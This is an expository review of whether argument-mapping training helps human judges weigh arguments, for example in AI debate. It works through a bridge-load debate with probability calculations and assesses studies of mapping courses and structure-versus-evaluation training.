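A opens with three points: the steel deck can bear 44 tonnes, the stone piers passed a load test for a lorry of this weight, and a 2021 survey found the foundations strong enough. B replies that a sign at the bridge limits lorries to 18 tonnes. A answers that the sign is older than the deck, which the council replaced in 2019. In the fourth turn, B says that a 2024 flood washed away much of the riverbed around the foundations, and adds that the deck's limit is really 42 tonnes. A concedes the figure, points out that 42 is still more than 40, and praises the quality of the steel. B closes by saying that A has admitted a mistake and that heavy lorries would keep the neighbours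 awake.

A trained judge might draw this map:

- A's claim: the bridge can carry a 40-tonne lorry.
  - Co-premise: the deck can bear the weight.
    - Objection: its limit is 42 tonnes, not 44.
      - Rebuttal: 42 is still more than 40.
  - Co-premise: the piers can bear the weight.
  - Co-premise: the foundations can bear the weight.
    - Reason: a survey in 2021 found them strong enough, and (unstated) nothing has weakened them since.
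      - Objection to the unstated premise: a flood in 2024 washed away much of the riverbed around them. (No answer from A.)
- B's claim: the bridge cannot carry a 40-tonne lorry.
  - Reason: a sign limits lorries to 18 tonnes, and (unstated) the limit still applies to the bridge as it is now.
    - Objection to the unstated premise: the sign is older than the deck. (No answer from B.)

A's three points are co-premises because the bridge fails if any one of its parts fails. A judge can use the Rabbit Rule to find the unstated premise about the foundations. A's conclusion is about the foundations today, but the survey describes them in 2021, so A also needs the premise that they haven't changed since. B uses the flood to challenge that premise. B can accept everything in the survey and still deny that it establishes A's conclusion.

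In the fifth turn, A answers only the harmless half of what B said. A judge who noticed only that A had replied might think A had dealt with all of it. On the map, A's reply goes under the point about the deck, and there is nothing under the point about the flood. The neighbours' sleep is not on the map because it has no bearing on what the bridge can carry.

B's remark about A's error is more tempting. Davies and colleagues find that students often count each side's errors and conclude that the side with more of them must be wrong. They point out that the side with the worst reasons may also have the one conclusive reason. Here the corrected figure leaves the deck strong enough, so the error changes nothing on the map. But a judge who can't check facts relies partly on A's word, and a wrong figure is some evidence that A's other figures are unreliable. The judge would be sensible to trust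 the load test slightly less, but not to treat the error as an objection to the foundations.

The judge can also disregard the sign, since B never answered the point about its age. The verdict then depends on whether the foundations are still strong enough.

### Putting numbers on the map

Suppose that before hearing about the flood, the judge is 90% confident in each of A's three co-premises. If they are independent of one another, the probability that all three are true is

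0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or about 0.73.

Three claims that each look safe therefore leave more than a one in four chance that A is wrong. Now suppose the unanswered flood lowers the judge's confidence in the foundations to 0.4:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.324, or about 0.32.

The verdict moves from A, with 73% confidence, to B, with 68%.

The product is the probability of A's answer only because the bridge can carry the lorry exactly when all three parts can. Many conclusions could be true even if the reason given for them fails. For such a conclusion, 0.32 would be the probability that the reason holds up, and the conclusion would be at least that likely. A judge who read 0.32 as the probability of the conclusion would be too quick to reject it.

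Multiplying also assumes that the premises are independent, so that learning one is true wouldn't change the probability of the others. That is doubtful here. If the same engineer assessed the deck, the piers and the foundations, carelessness could have made all three assessments wrong. Without the assumption, the judge can only calculate a range for the chance that all three premises are true. It can't be higher than the chance of the least likely premise, or lower than 1 minus the sum of the premises' chances of being false. The range is 0.7 to 0.9 before the flood and 0.2 to 0.4 afterwards. B wins with or without the assumption, so it affects the judge's confidence but not the verdict.

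Separate reasons behave very differently. Suppose the question had been whether a 40-tonne lorry had ever crossed the bridge, and A had cited three sightings. One genuine sighting would be enough, so A's evidence would fail only if all three were false. With 90% confidence in each, and again assuming independence, the probability that at least one is genuine is

1 − (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.999.

If an objection lowers confidence in one sighting to 0.4, the figure becomes

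1 − (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.994.

The same loss of confidence that reversed the first verdict makes almost no difference to the second.

### The same map with a false premise

Now suppose B made up the flood. The transcript and the correct map stay the same, so the judge follows every step, arrives at 0.32 and rejects a strong bridge.

Critical Thinking Skills BV cautions that a map shows the structure of an argument and that the claims in its boxes may be false. Davies and colleagues explain that every line of reasoning has to stop somewhere, ideally at a source that people accept without further argument, such as data or an expert's opinion. In this debate, the line of reasoning about the flood stops at a claim that B only asserts.

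A could have denied that there had been a flood, but this would have helped only partly, because the judge would then have had two unsupported assertions to choose between. If the judge thought the invented flood as likely as not, confidence in the foundations would be 0.65, halfway between 0.9 and 0.4. The product, which is the judge's confidence in the right answer, would still fall from 0.73 to about 0.53.

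From the map, the judge can see which fact to ask about. If a debater could answer with a river record that the judge could trust, that might settle the debate. Debaters in the experiments of Michael and colleagues and of Khan and colleagues had a comparable source, because they could produce verified quotations. Without one, the judge knows which claim is in dispute but still has to guess whether it is true.

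### Why mapping might help

These examples show what mapping could do when done well. It is less certain why mapping should improve reasoning. Van Gelder designed Rationale and believes that mapping works, but he notes in *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (2015) that researchers have done little work on the causes. The explanations below are hypotheses, and the evidence for them is mixed.

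A judge who maps a debate may have less to hold in mind. Van Gelder (2007), in *Complementation*, a draft paper, compares following a complex argument to playing noughts and crosses without pen and paper. Most people find it hard to remember the board, let alone plan a move, and he thinks a map can help with an argument as paper helps with the game. Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2013), in *An examination of the effects of argument mapping on students' memory*, say that in prose a claim and the objection to it may be paragraphs or pages apart, so a reader has to build the structure mentally while still taking in the text.

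Their experiments support part of this. In *The evaluation of argument mapping as a learning tool* (2010), the same three researchers gave 400 undergraduates ten minutes to study an argument about whether computers can think, either as a map or as text. Those who studied maps remembered more of the argument but did not understand it better. In the 2013 experiments, the researchers showed students a statement from the argument and asked for the reason or objection that went with it. Reading or drawing maps improved immediate recall. Remembering which objection goes with which claim would help a judge, but it should matter less in a debate than in an examination because a judge can usually look back at the transcript.

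In *Complementation*, van Gelder also argues that people take in colour, shape and position almost without effort. He gives two sentences, one saying that dogs, wolves and chimps are social animals like us, and the other that humans are not the only inventors of morality. Someone reading them as prose has to work out which supports the other, but in a map the supporting reason sits in a green box under the claim, so the viewer can see its role before reading it.

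This benefit goes to whoever reads a finished map. Before colouring a box green, a judge who draws the map has to decide that it supports the claim above it, which is slow work. The judge would benefit later, when returning to the map to see which objections have no reply.

Mapping may also help by slowing people's reading, because it makes them go through a text claim by claim. Judges who give a verdict after a single round could gain from anything that slowed them down. If this were the whole explanation, though, the compulsory extra round that Michael and colleagues suggested might work as well as a course in mapping, with less effort.

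*Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on effort and speed, although its participants read maps drawn by software rather than drawing their own. On verbal problems, those who saw an AI system's reasoning as a map accepted fewer of its wrong answers than those who saw it as text. They rated the task as more demanding but spent no more time on each problem. Felt effort is only a rough guide to the load on memory, so the higher ratings do not refute the first hypothesis. *Argumentative Reasoning*, a review of research on how people develop and learn skills in argument, treats the precise role of working memory as an open question.

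Another possibility, which van Gelder suggests in his 2015 chapter, is that practice with maps gives people mental templates for the shapes arguments take. A judge with such templates might notice, without drawing a map, that nobody had answered the flood. Most of the effort would then go into the training rather than into each later debate.

### What mapping costs

According to van Gelder, philosophers and others trained in argument analysis can find even a short text surprisingly difficult to map. Learners need good feedback, and few instructors are skilled enough to give it. Davies and colleagues concede that students may find the rigour onerous. These are serious obstacles if a debate programme needs thousands of judges, as Irving and Askell thought it might.

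Simpler notation could make argument mapping easier to learn. Jeuris built a website for the general public with only three ideas to learn: statements, support and opposition. Over six weeks, 18 users posted 128 statements. They still found contributing to an argument complex, but most learned to do it effectively with minimal guidance. The study did not test whether they became better at judging who was right.

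Length is another problem. Harrell finds that a diagram becomes hard to take in as a whole beyond about 25 boxes. Harrell's own diagram of the Russell and Copleston debate had reached at least 18 claims with three-quarters of the debate still to go. The six short turns about the bridge produce 13 claims, counting the unstated ones, so a full map of one of Khan and colleagues' longer debates could easily pass 25. A judge could map only the part that decides the verdict, but one purpose of the map is to find that part. Harrell would like software that shows each argument as a single box and expands it on request.

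Using numbers risks false precision, because the judge's 0.9 and 0.4 are guesses and multiplying them does not make the result any more reliable. The result also depends on how finely the judge divides an argument. Three co-premises at 0.9 give 0.73, but if the judge splits each one in two and gives every part 0.9, the product falls to 0.53, although nothing about the bridge has changed. The judge would have to give each smaller claim a higher figure, or the side that explains itself in more detail will look weaker.

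The choice of formula also affects the result. *Glassbox* (Nowak, Bickov and colleagues, 2026) presents a chat program that maps an AI model's stated reasoning and lets the user change the confidence figures. In one example, a user raises confidence in a supporting claim from 0.60 to 0.90, and confidence in the conclusion rises from 40% to 52%. If the claim had been a co-premise and the program had multiplied the confidence figures, as the judge of the bridge did, the same change would have raised confidence in the conclusion to 60%. Nowak and colleagues have not yet studied whether their maps help people detect errors.

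Finally, Hahn and colleagues expect even competent analysts to disagree over how to draw a map, and these disagreements could affect verdicts. Woods argues in *Diagramming Objections to Independent Premises* that the usual practice of giving each independent premise its own arrow can hide an important ambiguity and makes objections to the reasoning difficult to draw. Davies and colleagues give an example in which it is unclear whether the premises are linked or independent. Somebody proposes a holiday in Rome because it would allow a visit to the other person's relatives and because such a visit is overdue. The first claim gives some support by itself, but the second gives none without the first. Davies and colleagues draw them as co-premises, though another analyst could reasonably give the first claim its own line.

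The choice makes little difference on the Rome map, but on the bridge map it could lead two judges who agree on every fact to opposite verdicts. A judge who wrongly treated A's three points as separate reasons, each sufficient by itself, would get 0.994 from the same figures that gave 0.32.

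## Does argument mapping training improve reasoning?

Beginners often mistake co-premises for separate reasons, the error that would reverse the verdict on the bridge. *Argument maps improve critical thinking* (Twardy, 2004) gives this as an example of an error that maps reveal. A teacher can see on the diagram where a student went wrong, and the student can then fix it. Teachers have run courses built on this idea since the late 1990s, and their students usually score higher on reasoning tests at the end than at the start. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from mapping, because few researchers have compared a mapping course with an equally demanding course without maps.

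### What students do on a mapping course

In most of the exercises, a student reads a short text and maps its argument. Van Gelder describes two variations, in which students map an argument of their own, often before writing an essay, or turn a finished map into prose. The exercises get harder as the course goes on.

The courses are based on the theory that people get better at reasoning, as at other skills, through a great deal of deliberate practice. *Improving critical thinking using web based argument mapping exercises with automated feedback* (Butchart, Forster and colleagues, 2009) calls this the quality practice hypothesis. Practice is deliberate when students are trying to improve, have help available, can't make certain mistakes early on, and gradually move on to harder problems. They also need to find out whether they were right. Advocates call the approach LAMP, for "lots of argument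 mapping practice", a name used in *Cognitive and Pedagogical Benefits of Argument Mapping* (Rider and Thomason, 2008).

Studies have differed in how much mapping practice students got and how their work was checked. At the University of Melbourne, where van Gelder's team developed the method, students worked in pairs and spent an average of ten hours over twelve weeks mapping arguments in Reason!Able, the program that preceded Rationale. They checked their maps against model answers. At Monash University, Butchart and colleagues gave students five to seven hours of mapping and wrote software that marked every step. A student highlighted a sentence, clicked a button to label it as the conclusion, a premise or a co-premise, and immediately saw a green tick or a red cross. In the first mapping exercises, students only had to identify the conclusion. In the last four weeks, they mapped an argument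 and then answered a multiple-choice question about the flaw in it.

Automatic marking saves teachers' time, but this version was crude. The program compared each answer with a single correct map, although Butchart and colleagues accept that a text often has more than one. It also showed students that they were wrong without explaining why.

Princeton University offered a much more intensive course, which Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018) evaluated in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*. Each seminar had 15 first-year students. In weekly sessions of about three hours, they worked in groups of two or three on extracts from philosophers such as Judith Jarvis Thomson and David Lewis, while three instructors went round helping. They spent an average of another 5.5 hours a week on problem sets. For the first four weeks they filled in the blanks in partly completed maps,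 and after that they made maps from the text alone. They could bring unfinished maps to a help session and revise them before handing them in. Each student received written comments every week, often with a model solution.

The instructors rarely explained the readings because they wanted students to work out the arguments by mapping them. They designed the course to give at least ten hours of practice a week, or about 120 hours over twelve weeks.

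### Gains over one semester

The Melbourne team gave its students the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, a 45-minute test with 34 multiple-choice questions, at the start and end of the semester. Van Gelder reports that scores rose by about 20%, which converts to an effect size of about 0.87 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread, and researchers generally put it at 4.45 questions for this test, so the average student got nearly four more questions right. That is a gain of about 11 percentage points, so the 20% must be relative to the starting score.

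Philosophers at Monash had doubted that argument mapping worked, and accepted a challenge to compare their students' gains with those of students at Melbourne. Twardy, an outsider who had shared their doubts, concluded that computer-based mapping more than tripled the gains from other methods.

*Does Philosophy Improve Critical Thinking Skills?* (Álvarez Ortiz, 2007) is a meta-analysis of 119 results from 52 studies of undergraduates. Álvarez Ortiz converted each result to an effect size and gave larger studies more weight. All the students had taken a test before and after their course, and she scaled the gains from longer courses to one semester.

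| Type of course | Results pooled | Average gain (standard deviations) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other subjects, no critical thinking teaching | 55 | 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.17 |
| Other subjects, some critical thinking teaching | 27 | 0.26 | 0.09 to 0.43 |
| Philosophy, no critical thinking teaching | 6 | 0.26 | 0.12 to 0.39 |
| Critical thinking course in a philosophy department, no mapping | 16 | 0.34 | 0.21 to 0.48 |
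| Critical thinking course in another department | 5 | 0.40 | 0.08 to 0.71 |
| Critical thinking course with mapping | 10 | 0.68 | 0.51 to 0.86 |
| Critical thinking course with lots of mapping practice | 7 | 0.78 | 0.67 to 0.89 |

The table shows much larger gains for mapping courses than for the alternatives. The evidence that more practice brings larger gains is weaker than it appears from the last two rows, because the seven results in the bottom row seem to be included in the ten in the row above. The numbers of results add up to 119 only if those seven are counted once.

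Van Gelder's own tally, which he published in 2015 as work in progress, covered 26 studies of mapping courses, many of them unpublished. The average gain was about 0.7. It was 0.85 in the 15 studies where mapping was the main activity, students had plenty of homework and the instructors were skilled.

All these figures compare students with themselves a few months earlier, and some of the students would have improved anyway. The differences between types of course are also hard to interpret, because the students, teachers and universities differed too. Every course with a lot of mapping practice was for first-year students in a philosophy department, so Álvarez Ortiz could not say whether mapping would be enough on its own in other settings. Her analysis was also not independent of the method's inventors, because Van Gelder supervised her thesis and his team had collected a considerable share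 of the data before she began.

A 2015 meta-analysis by Abrami and colleagues found a mean effect of 0.30 for critical thinking teaching of all kinds. That number measures how far the trained students ended up ahead of a comparison group, so it shouldn't be compared directly with the before-and-after gain of 0.7 for mapping courses. Subtracting the 0.12 that students gain in a semester without any critical thinking teaching leaves mapping with a little under 0.6, still about twice the general figure. But this assumes that students who took a mapping course would otherwise have progressed at the average rate for students elsewhere. Studies with their own comparison groups don't need that assumption, and they found a smaller advantage for mapping.

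### The same course with and without maps

Between 2004 and 2006, Butchart and colleagues taught five versions of one Monash course, keeping the content as similar as they could and changing the teaching method each semester. Students who mapped arguments with automatic feedback gained 0.45 standard deviations on the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, or about two questions, compared with 0.19 for students in the standard version. Students who mapped arguments in Reason!Able without automatic feedback gained 0.22, so mapping without the feedback added almost nothing to the standard course.

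The difference between 0.45 and 0.19 is only weak evidence that the feedback caused the improvement. Each version had only 40 to 65 students in the analysis, and the margin of error for the difference runs from about −0.1 to 0.6. Butchart and colleagues say they can't draw a reliable conclusion from it.

A version without maps did about as well as the best mapping version. It used peer instruction, in which students vote on the answer to a multiple-choice question and, if the class is divided, spend a minute or two trying to convince a neighbour before voting again. These students gained 0.40. When each student's gain was measured as a share of the marks still available, they gained 17%, compared with 14% for the students who had mapped with automatic feedback. Butchart and colleagues infer that simply teaching better may help students as much as any technique specific to critical thinking.

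Teachers at Carnegie Mellon University made a similar comparison in 2004, across nine classes of an introductory philosophy course. Students in some classes had two lectures on argument diagrams, then drew them by hand in weekly homework. Students in the other classes paraphrased arguments or listed their premises, and also received comments on their work. The teachers wrote their own test, in which students read short arguments, identified the premises and conclusion, said how the premises were connected, and explained whether the argument was good.

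In both semesters of the experiment, students who had learned to diagram improved by about 22 percentage points and the others by about 18. The difference was 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, and was statistically significant after adjusting for starting scores. This comparison is fairer than most because both groups had practised analysing arguments. However, students chose which class to join, and the test covered how premises connect. The diagramming classes had taught this directly, while in the other classes each instructor decided how much to cover it.

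### The Princeton seminar

Cullen and colleagues provide the best evidence that an intensive mapping seminar improves reasoning. They tested 105 Princeton first-years who took the seminar between 2013 and 2017 and 56 who did not. Each student answered one set of Logical Reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and a second set 85 days later. The texts and questions were very different from those in the seminar. Half the students took the two sets in the opposite order, so that a difference in difficulty between the sets would not be mistaken for improvement.

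Seminar students got an average of 2.6 more questions right the second time, and the control group got 0.48 more. Cullen and colleagues don't report how many questions each set contained, but a Logical Reasoning section of the LSAT normally has 24 to 26. If each set had 25 questions, the seminar students would have improved by about ten percentage points and the controls by about two.

Part of the difference is due to where the two groups started. The controls averaged 17.4 questions right on the first test and the seminar students 15.9. Students with lower first scores tended to improve more, by 0.4 of a question for every question they were behind. The seminar students' lower start therefore accounts for

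0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6

of a question. Taking this away from the difference of 2.1 leaves 1.5 questions, or about six percentage points. The margin of error runs from roughly three points to nine, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the benefit could be fairly small.

The published effect size of 0.71 (95% range 0.37 to 1.04) makes the result look too large when compared with other studies. It matches the 2.1-question difference divided by the standard deviation of the students' improvements, which was about three questions. Butchart and colleagues and Álvarez Ortiz instead divide by the standard deviation of test scores, which was 4.1 at Princeton. On that scale, the seminar's advantage was about 0.52, or 0.37 after adjusting for starting scores.

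Cullen and colleagues also compared essays by 15 seminar students with essays by 44 students from Princeton's large introductory philosophy course. Both groups had the same readings and wrote on the same topics. A grader scored the essays for structure, accuracy and understanding without knowing what the study was testing or who had written each essay. The seminar students did better on all three, most clearly on understanding, where they averaged 7.5 out of 9 and the other students averaged 5.8. Overall, the seminar students scored 0.87 standard deviations higher.

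Because there were so few seminar essays, the true advantage could be anywhere from 0.26 to 1.48. The students wrote no comparable essay before the course, so some of the difference may have existed already. Still, the result is relevant to a judge, who also has to understand somebody else's argument before deciding whether it is right.

It is unclear whether the seminar caused these gains, because Princeton's enrolment rules prevented random assignment. The researchers concentrated on recruiting controls who had been interested in the seminar but had not got a place. These students were a better comparison than students in general, and they planned to major in similar subjects to the seminar students. But entry to the seminar was by application, and those who got in may have been keener to improve. They may also have tried harder on the final test, since they had just finished a course that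 they rated 4.9 out of 5, while the controls took the test for $20 or as unpaid volunteers. Van Gelder notes that motivation can make a huge difference to scores on such tests.

A bigger limitation is that the controls had no training in argument analysis. Besides maps, the seminar gave students hard texts, many hours of practice, small-group discussion, three instructors and weekly comments. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of the maps from the effect of everything else. They did establish fairly well that the whole package improves reasoning more than an ordinary semester at Princeton.

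The comparisons fall closer together when all of them are in standard deviations of test scores:

| Comparison | What the comparison group did | Advantage of mapping students |
|---|---|---|
| Álvarez Ortiz | Critical thinking courses in philosophy departments, without mapping | 0.34 |
| Butchart and colleagues, automatic feedback | The same course without maps | 0.26 |
| Butchart and colleagues, no automatic feedback | The same course without maps | 0.03 |
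| Carnegie Mellon classes | The same course, with arguments as lists or paraphrases | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Cullen and colleagues | An ordinary semester, with no argument training | 0.52 (0.37 adjusted) |

Argument mapping's advantage over other ways of teaching reasoning is between zero and a third of a standard deviation. An advantage of a third would move an average student from the 50th to about the 63rd percentile of the comparison group. The Princeton result is larger, but the seminar's students were compared with students who had no argument training, and the adjusted figure of 0.37 is only slightly above the average of 0.30 that Abrami and colleagues found for critical thinking teaching in general.

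### Whether the tests can be trusted

Most of the early evidence depends on the California test, which has serious faults. Cullen and colleagues cite research showing that answers to its questions don't correlate well with one another, as they should if the questions all measured the same ability. The test's two forms also differ in difficulty and share some identical or almost identical questions.

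A difference in difficulty between the forms would affect the Monash results, because Butchart and colleagues gave every student form A first and form B at the end. The measured gains for all five versions of the course will be too large if form B is easier and too small if it is harder. The versions can still be compared with each other, since the error is the same for each, but the size of the gains is less certain.

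The most worrying evidence comes from studies in which the same students took both tests. According to Cullen and colleagues, these studies found the usual large gains on the California test but gains only a third as large on the LSAT. At that ratio, a gain of 0.8 on the California test would correspond to about 0.27 on the LSAT, or roughly one more question right.

Cullen and colleagues suggest that the poor quality of the California test may be part of the reason. If poor quality only means inconsistent questions, it can't be the whole reason, because inconsistency adds random variation to scores, which normally makes an effect size smaller. Better explanations are that students may remember repeated questions, or that the test may closely match what the courses teach. In either case, the LSAT would better show whether students can reason about unfamiliar material. That makes the Princeton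 gains more impressive, but they are also unusual, and nobody has shown why that seminar raised LSAT scores when other mapping courses had done little to raise them.

Results from other tests are also inconsistent. *The Institutional Assessment of Critical Thinking* describes how Baker, an American college, measured its students' progress with an essay test from 1990 to 1996 and with the California test afterward. Students improved on both, but the results differed.

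Van der Brugge (2018) raises a more basic objection in *The Use of Argument Mapping in Improving Critical Thinking*. She argues that nobody has defined critical thinking clearly enough to guide teaching or testing, and that most tests of it fail the normal standards for psychological tests. Even when a test is reliable, it is unclear whether it measures anything beyond intelligence or careful reading. Van der Brugge, who helped design the Princeton study, still thinks mapping has the clearest case for effectiveness of any teaching method.

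Her objection matters less for judges than for teachers. People running a debate programme would be satisfied if training made judges read more carefully, whether or not it made them better critical thinkers in general. But they do need to know how often judges choose the right answer, and a higher score on either test is only indirect evidence of that.

### The diagram or the practice?

No course-length study cleanly separates the effect of drawing maps from the effect of practice. To do so, researchers would have to give two groups the same texts, hours and feedback, and have only one group draw maps. The Carnegie Mellon comparison came fairly close, but the classes had different instructors and homework.

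*The promotion of critical thinking skills through argument mapping* reports a trial with a more suitable design. Dwyer and colleagues divided 81 psychology students among a group that learned mapping, a group that learned to write hierarchical outlines, and a control group. Outlining is a good comparison because an indented outline also shows which points fall under which, but without boxes and arrows. However, with about 27 students in each group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is around half a standard deviation. That is larger than any advantage mapping has shown over other argument training, so a trial of this size could easily miss a real benefit.

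The same researchers later studied reflective judgement, the ability to reason about problems that have no certain answer. In *The effects of argument mapping-infused critical thinking instruction on reflective judgement performance* (2015), they report that the control group improved significantly too, so the trained group's gain may not be due entirely to the training.

Newer research has added many studies but few strong ones. *Charting the field* (2025), a review of argument visualisation in higher education, found 45 studies in a February 2024 search. Of these, 34 were quasi-experiments, which generally lack random assignment, and 26 had fewer than 50 participants. The studies used such different measures, from standard tests to students' own maps, that the reviewers did not try to calculate an average effect.

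Many of the 45 studies have little to do with training judges. Only 11 taught students how arguments work, while 18 just showed them how to use the software. Students of English as a foreign language were the largest single group, often using maps to plan essays. In one of the larger studies, 190 such students in China wrote better arguments after planning with maps, but this doesn't show that they would judge other people's arguments better. *Charting the Field* (2025) concludes that robust evidence remains scarce, and the journal's correction keeps that conclusion.

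Defenders of mapping object that weak results often come from testing poor versions of the method. In *How do you help your students to achieve really worthwhile gains in critical thinking skills?* (2006), van Gelder complains that outsiders who test the Melbourne approach keep leaving out one crucial ingredient or another. The most important is a large amount of practice, which must also be of good quality. In his view, a study without enough practice, or without good practice, reveals little about the method.

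Some evidence supports his view. Butchart and colleagues note that the Melbourne students did more mapping than their own students, and did it in pairs. They also cite an analysis of the Melbourne students' software logs, which found a correlation of 0.31 between hours of practice and gains on the California test. But that correlation accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in gains, and students who practiced more may have been more determined to improve.

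If mapping works only with plenty of practice and skilled teachers, as this defence holds, preparing the thousands of judges whom Irving and Askell had in mind would take a lot of time and many instructors. Training 1,000 judges on the Princeton model would take 67 seminars, each with three instructors, and about 120,000 hours of the judges' time. And if practice is what matters most, judges might improve just as much by spending the same hours analysing arguments in prose.

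Davies, in *Computer-Aided Argument Mapping and the Teaching of Critical Thinking*, puts the burden of proof on those who would keep relying on prose alone, and sees no compelling reason to do so if there are better ways to handle arguments. A comparison with equal practice would test whether mapping is a better way. Cullen and colleagues were already running laboratory experiments of that kind when they published their results, on a much smaller scale than a course. In these experiments, one group studied diagrams and another studied matching descriptions in prose.

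Van der Brugge reviewed the mixed results of a Melbourne project in 2011 and 2012, which had combined mapping with other proven teaching techniques. She concluded that maps probably work as a medium between teacher and student, which gives some credit to both the diagram and the teaching. This fits Twardy's experience. Vague wording can hide a misunderstanding in an essay, but on a map the student has to place each claim, and a teacher can point to the one in the wrong place. If van der Brugge is right, judges who are given a mapping program and left to practise alone would miss much of the benefit. Consistent with this, the Monash students who used Reason!Able without automatic feedback gained little.

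She suggests that teachers give up the muddled idea of critical thinking and teach students to read well and understand the basic structure of arguments, skills that even very bright students could improve a lot. Judges of AI debate seem to have room to improve at these skills too, since Michael and colleagues' judges missed clear arguments.

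## Does learning to see an argument's structure help people tell good arguments from bad?

People can map an argument correctly without noticing that it is a bad one. In the example from Parrish and colleagues, a writer inferred that aliens were bounty hunters because they wanted their captives undamaged. The correct map of that argument has one claim with one reason under it, and it would look the same if the reason were good.

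Mapping courses mainly teach structure skill, the ability to identify the parts of an argument and how they connect. A judge also needs evaluation skill, the ability to tell whether the reasons given support the claim. Berkle, Schmitt and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring university students' ability to recognize argument structures and fallacies*, describe structure skill as a prerequisite for evaluation skill. That is plausible, since nobody can weigh a reason without knowing what it is a reason for. But people can have structure skill and still lack evaluation skill, and psychologists have tested whether teaching structure is enough to improve evaluation.

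### How researchers test each skill

In a typical structure test, students read a short argument and sort its sentences into the roles that Toulmin described. Von der Mühlen, Richter and colleagues (2018), in *How to improve argumentation comprehension in university students*, give an example about eggs:

- Claim: people should not eat eggs.
- Datum: eggs contain a lot of cholesterol.
- Warrant: a lot of cholesterol is unhealthy.
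- Backing: it may lead to coronary disease.
- Rebuttal: eggs may not raise the risk for everybody.

In this scheme, a "rebuttal" is an exception or counter-argument to the claim, not a reply to an objection. Students can get full marks without forming a view on whether eggs are bad for people.

In an evaluation test, students judge whether an argument is good. One argument in the training materials of von der Mühlen's doctoral thesis, *Fostering Students' Epistemic Competences when Dealing with Scientific Literature* (2018), comes from someone who spent two weeks in Manchester, had rain every day, and concluded that England is a very rainy country. Students mark such an argument as plausible or implausible, and if they choose implausible, they pick the fallacy from a list. The fallacy here is overgeneralisation. England may well be rainy, but two weeks in one city don't establish that. They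 would support the weaker conclusion that it probably rains quite a lot in Manchester.

Many students answer such questions by asking themselves whether they believe the conclusion. Berkle and colleagues cite a study in which first-semester psychology students made 44% of their judgements intuitively and considered whether the reasons were relevant and sufficient in only 12%. A judge with this habit would be prone to the belief bias that worried Irving and colleagues.

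Seeing an argument's structure and judging its quality both involve finding the implicit premise. Von der Mühlen opens the thesis with an argument that exams are unnecessary, because good students study with or without them and bad students don't study either way. A mapper who looks for the unstated premise will write that every student is either good or bad. Once that premise is written down, it is easy to see that the argument leaves out average students, who may study only because an exam is coming.

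Circular arguments are harder to catch this way. In one of the thesis's practice items, the claim is that people feel more attracted to each other if they share opinions, and the reason is that their liking for each other increases. The missing premise is that liking somebody is much the same as feeling attracted to them. That is true, so a mapper could add it, find nothing to dispute and move on, even though the reason only repeats the claim.

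Evaluating arguments may take more than one skill. Berkle and colleagues tested 323 students and found that recognising circular and irrelevant arguments formed a separate dimension from recognising overgeneralisations and errors of formal logic. Someone who is good at catching one kind of flaw may therefore not be good at catching the other.

### Teaching structure alone

M. Anne Britt, a psychologist at Northern Illinois University, found that high-school and college students identified the main claims and reasons in an argument only 30% of the time (Viadero, 2009, *Researchers Try to Promote Students' Ability to Argue*). In 16% of the errors, they mistook the counterclaim for the main argument, which could lead a judge to credit a point to the wrong side.

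In 2004, Britt and her colleagues tested a tutorial of about ten minutes on university students. It defined the parts of an argument and gave steps for finding them. The tutorial helped students who were reading only to understand the argument, but not those who were reading to rebut it. This is discouraging for judges, who read to find out which side is wrong. The second group may have learned the lesson but not used it because they had a different goal.

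Von der Mühlen and colleagues tested a longer lesson, randomly assigning 53 psychology students to an hour of training on argument structure or an hour of speed-reading practice. The structure group learned Toulmin's scheme, watched two videos in which an expert broke an argument into its parts, and sorted the sentences of 12 practice arguments, with feedback on each. Both groups took a structure test a week before the training, 15 minutes after it and four weeks later.

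The training did not significantly raise overall scores, but it did help with the hardest material. Trained students identified 64% of warrants, compared with 41% for the speed-readers. In arguments that began with a reason instead of the claim, the trained students scored 68% and the speed-readers 53%. Warrants matter for judging because they state why the reason is supposed to support the claim. But the test printed every warrant, whereas a judge often has to work out unstated ones.

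The benefit also depended on students' grades. Among students whose grades were one standard deviation above average, the trained group scored 86% and the speed-readers 70%. Among those one standard deviation below, the trained group scored 61% and the speed-readers 64%, so the training made no detectable difference.

Four weeks later the trained group had no significant advantage, but they still felt more confident with Toulmin's scheme than they had at the start. Their average confidence on a six-point scale had risen from 3.2 to 4.8 after the training, and was still 3.7 at the end. Anyone training judges would have to watch for this, because a judge who keeps the confidence but not the skill will be badly calibrated.

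The same students also took an evaluation test each time. The published article leaves out the results, but von der Mühlen reports them in the thesis. Structure training did not make students better at telling plausible arguments from implausible ones or at naming the fallacy, either immediately or four weeks later. Students' scores on one test also did not predict their scores on the other.

The thesis experiment is the most direct evidence on whether learning to identify an argument's structure also makes people better at evaluating it. The coefficient implies that the trained group did about two percentage points better than the speed-readers on evaluation, give or take roughly eight points. The experiment therefore rules out a large immediate benefit, but it could have missed a smaller, useful one. It also tested only one hour of sorting sentences into roles, which is much less training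 than a semester of drawing maps and supplying missing premises.

A later experiment produced more lasting gains in the skill of recognizing an argument's structure. Wertgen, Münchow and colleagues (2025), in *Lasting benefits of a web‑based training in understanding informal arguments*, recruited 100 students for a voluntary 45-minute online session. Trained students improved more than an active control group, which received a different training, and kept their gains for four weeks. However, only 31 of the 100 took the final test. People who return for a third voluntary session are probably more motivated than those who don't, and the more motivated students in this experiment put more into the exercises and gained more from them. The result shows that gains from a short lesson can last for motivated learners, but it may overstate how long they last for others.

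Wertgen and colleagues also found that students who started with low scores on a structure test gained most, whereas von der Mühlen's training helped students with high grades most. Grades and structure scores are different measures, and neither sample was large, so it would be premature to select trainees based on either result. In both experiments, gains were greatest on complex arguments, which is encouraging because debates are complex. But Wertgen and colleagues measured only structure skill, so their result doesn't show that anyone became better at evaluating arguments.

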